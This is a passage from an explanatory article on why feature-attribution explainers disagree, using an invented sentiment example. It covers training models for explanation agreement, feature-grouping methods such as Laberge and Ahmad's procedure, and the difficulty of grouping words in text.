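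But the new model gives "bad, fun" 1.1 points, while the original gives it 0.6. If a text needs 0.8 points for a positive label, only the new model labels it positive. Removing "not" lowers the score by 0.5 points in the new model and by 1.0 in the original. If the original model refused someone a loan or removed their post, they could not rely on an explanation of the new model to learn why.

A model trained to make its explanations agree could be about as accurate as the original and still behave differently. Two classifiers that are each right on 83% of texts could give different labels to as many as 34% of them. To find out how much the training changed the model, a researcher would need to compare its outputs with the original's, including on texts with words removed.

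A bank might still reasonably use the new model from the start, giving up a point of accuracy for a model that is easier to explain. *EXAGREE* takes a related approach. It considers several similarly accurate models and chooses the one that best satisfies the people who will use the explanations. But its measure combines faithfulness with plausibility, so a higher score could mean only that the explanations look more convincing.

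### Grouping features

Grouping keeps the original model but changes what the explainer scores. Laberge and Ahmad, who proved that interactions between groups cause disagreement, also developed a way to find groups with fewer such interactions. A third-party summary of Laberge and Ahmad's paper describes the procedure:

1. Start with single features, or with small square patches of an image.
2. Score each group once by its effect alone and once by the effect of removing it. A large difference means that it interacts strongly with other groups.
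3. Take the group with the largest difference and merge it with the group it interacts with most.
4. Repeat until the differences are small enough or only a chosen number of groups remains.

For "not bad, fun", the differences are 1.0 for "not", 1.0 for "bad" and 0 for "fun". The procedure merges "not" with "bad" and can then stop, because the phrase scores 1.0 under both methods.

According to the summary, the procedure recovered the correct groups in artificial data. On a table of marketing data, explainers agreed more as the groups grew, and measures of unfaithfulness fell towards zero. In tests of three image networks on photographs, the groups gave less disagreement and lower infidelity than regular grids or a standard image segmentation method with the same average patch size.

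The comparison at equal patch size matters because larger groups make agreement easier. If the procedure merged every feature into one group, all the explainers would give that group the whole difference between the model's output and the baseline. Their scores would agree and be correct, but the explanation would show only that the whole input caused the prediction. Laberge and Ahmad also ask in their slides how to interpret a group's contribution. A score of 1.0 for "not bad" is correct, but it doesn't show that the phrase needs both words.

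Dividing the inputs into regions is an alternative to merging features. Laberge and colleagues did this in earlier work, using a decision tree to look for regions where the model has few interactions. In texts that contain "not", the invented model has no interactions, because "bad" always adds 1.0 point. Explainers that stay within this region can agree on "bad" and "fun", but they can't measure the effect of removing "not", because that would take the text out of the region.

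Neither merging "not" with "bad" nor separating texts by "not" determines what should replace a missing word. Explainers can therefore still disagree about words that tend to occur together, which *GRANITE* identifies as the other main cause of disagreement.

Some researchers build the groups into the model instead. *Sum-of-Parts Models* (2023) proves that scores for single features must have very large errors on faithfulness tests in some simple settings, while scores for groups can avoid them. A later version by You, Qu and colleagues converts an existing network into one that learns the groups during training, and reports strong performance on images and language. Like training for agreement, this creates a new model, so its groups don't necessarily explain the original.

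### What grouping words would require

Laberge and Ahmad tested tables and images, but text is harder to handle. A column in a table, such as income, has the same meaning in every row, so one grouping of the columns can work for the whole dataset. Words interact differently in each sentence, so a text explainer would probably have to group the words again for each one.

On images, the procedure merges only neighbouring patches. A similar rule would work for "not bad" but fail for "I did not find this film bad", where three words separate "not" and "bad". Allowing any two words to merge takes a lot of computation. A text of 24 words has 276 pairs, and a review of 774 words has 299,151. The procedure doesn't have to measure every pair, but each merge could still require comparing one group with hundreds of others.

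Kamp and colleagues avoided this problem by using a parser to group tokens into phrases, which reduced the average text from 24.4 tokens to 15.3 phrases. The parser uses grammar and not the classifier, so two words that interact strongly can end up in different phrases. Explainers agreed more on these phrases than on tokens, but Kamp and colleagues didn't test whether the phrases were more faithful.

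A phrase also needs its own score, because adding up the removal scores for "not" and "bad" would count their interaction twice. Kamp and colleagues doubt that combining word scores makes sense at all, because explainers prefer different kinds of words. For explainers that work by removing words, it is safer to remove the whole phrase and run the classifier again.

Researchers have started to look at larger units of text. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) explores explanations of text segments as a way to reduce disagreement in summarisation. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) note in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* that earlier studies examined scores for tokens, pairs of interacting tokens and interacting phrases only in isolation. To test whether grouping words makes text rationales more faithful, a researcher could use phrase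 scores and token scores to choose the same number of words to delete from each text, then compare the effects on the original classifier. Deleting random phrases of the same length would show how much of any gain came simply from removing neighbouring words together.
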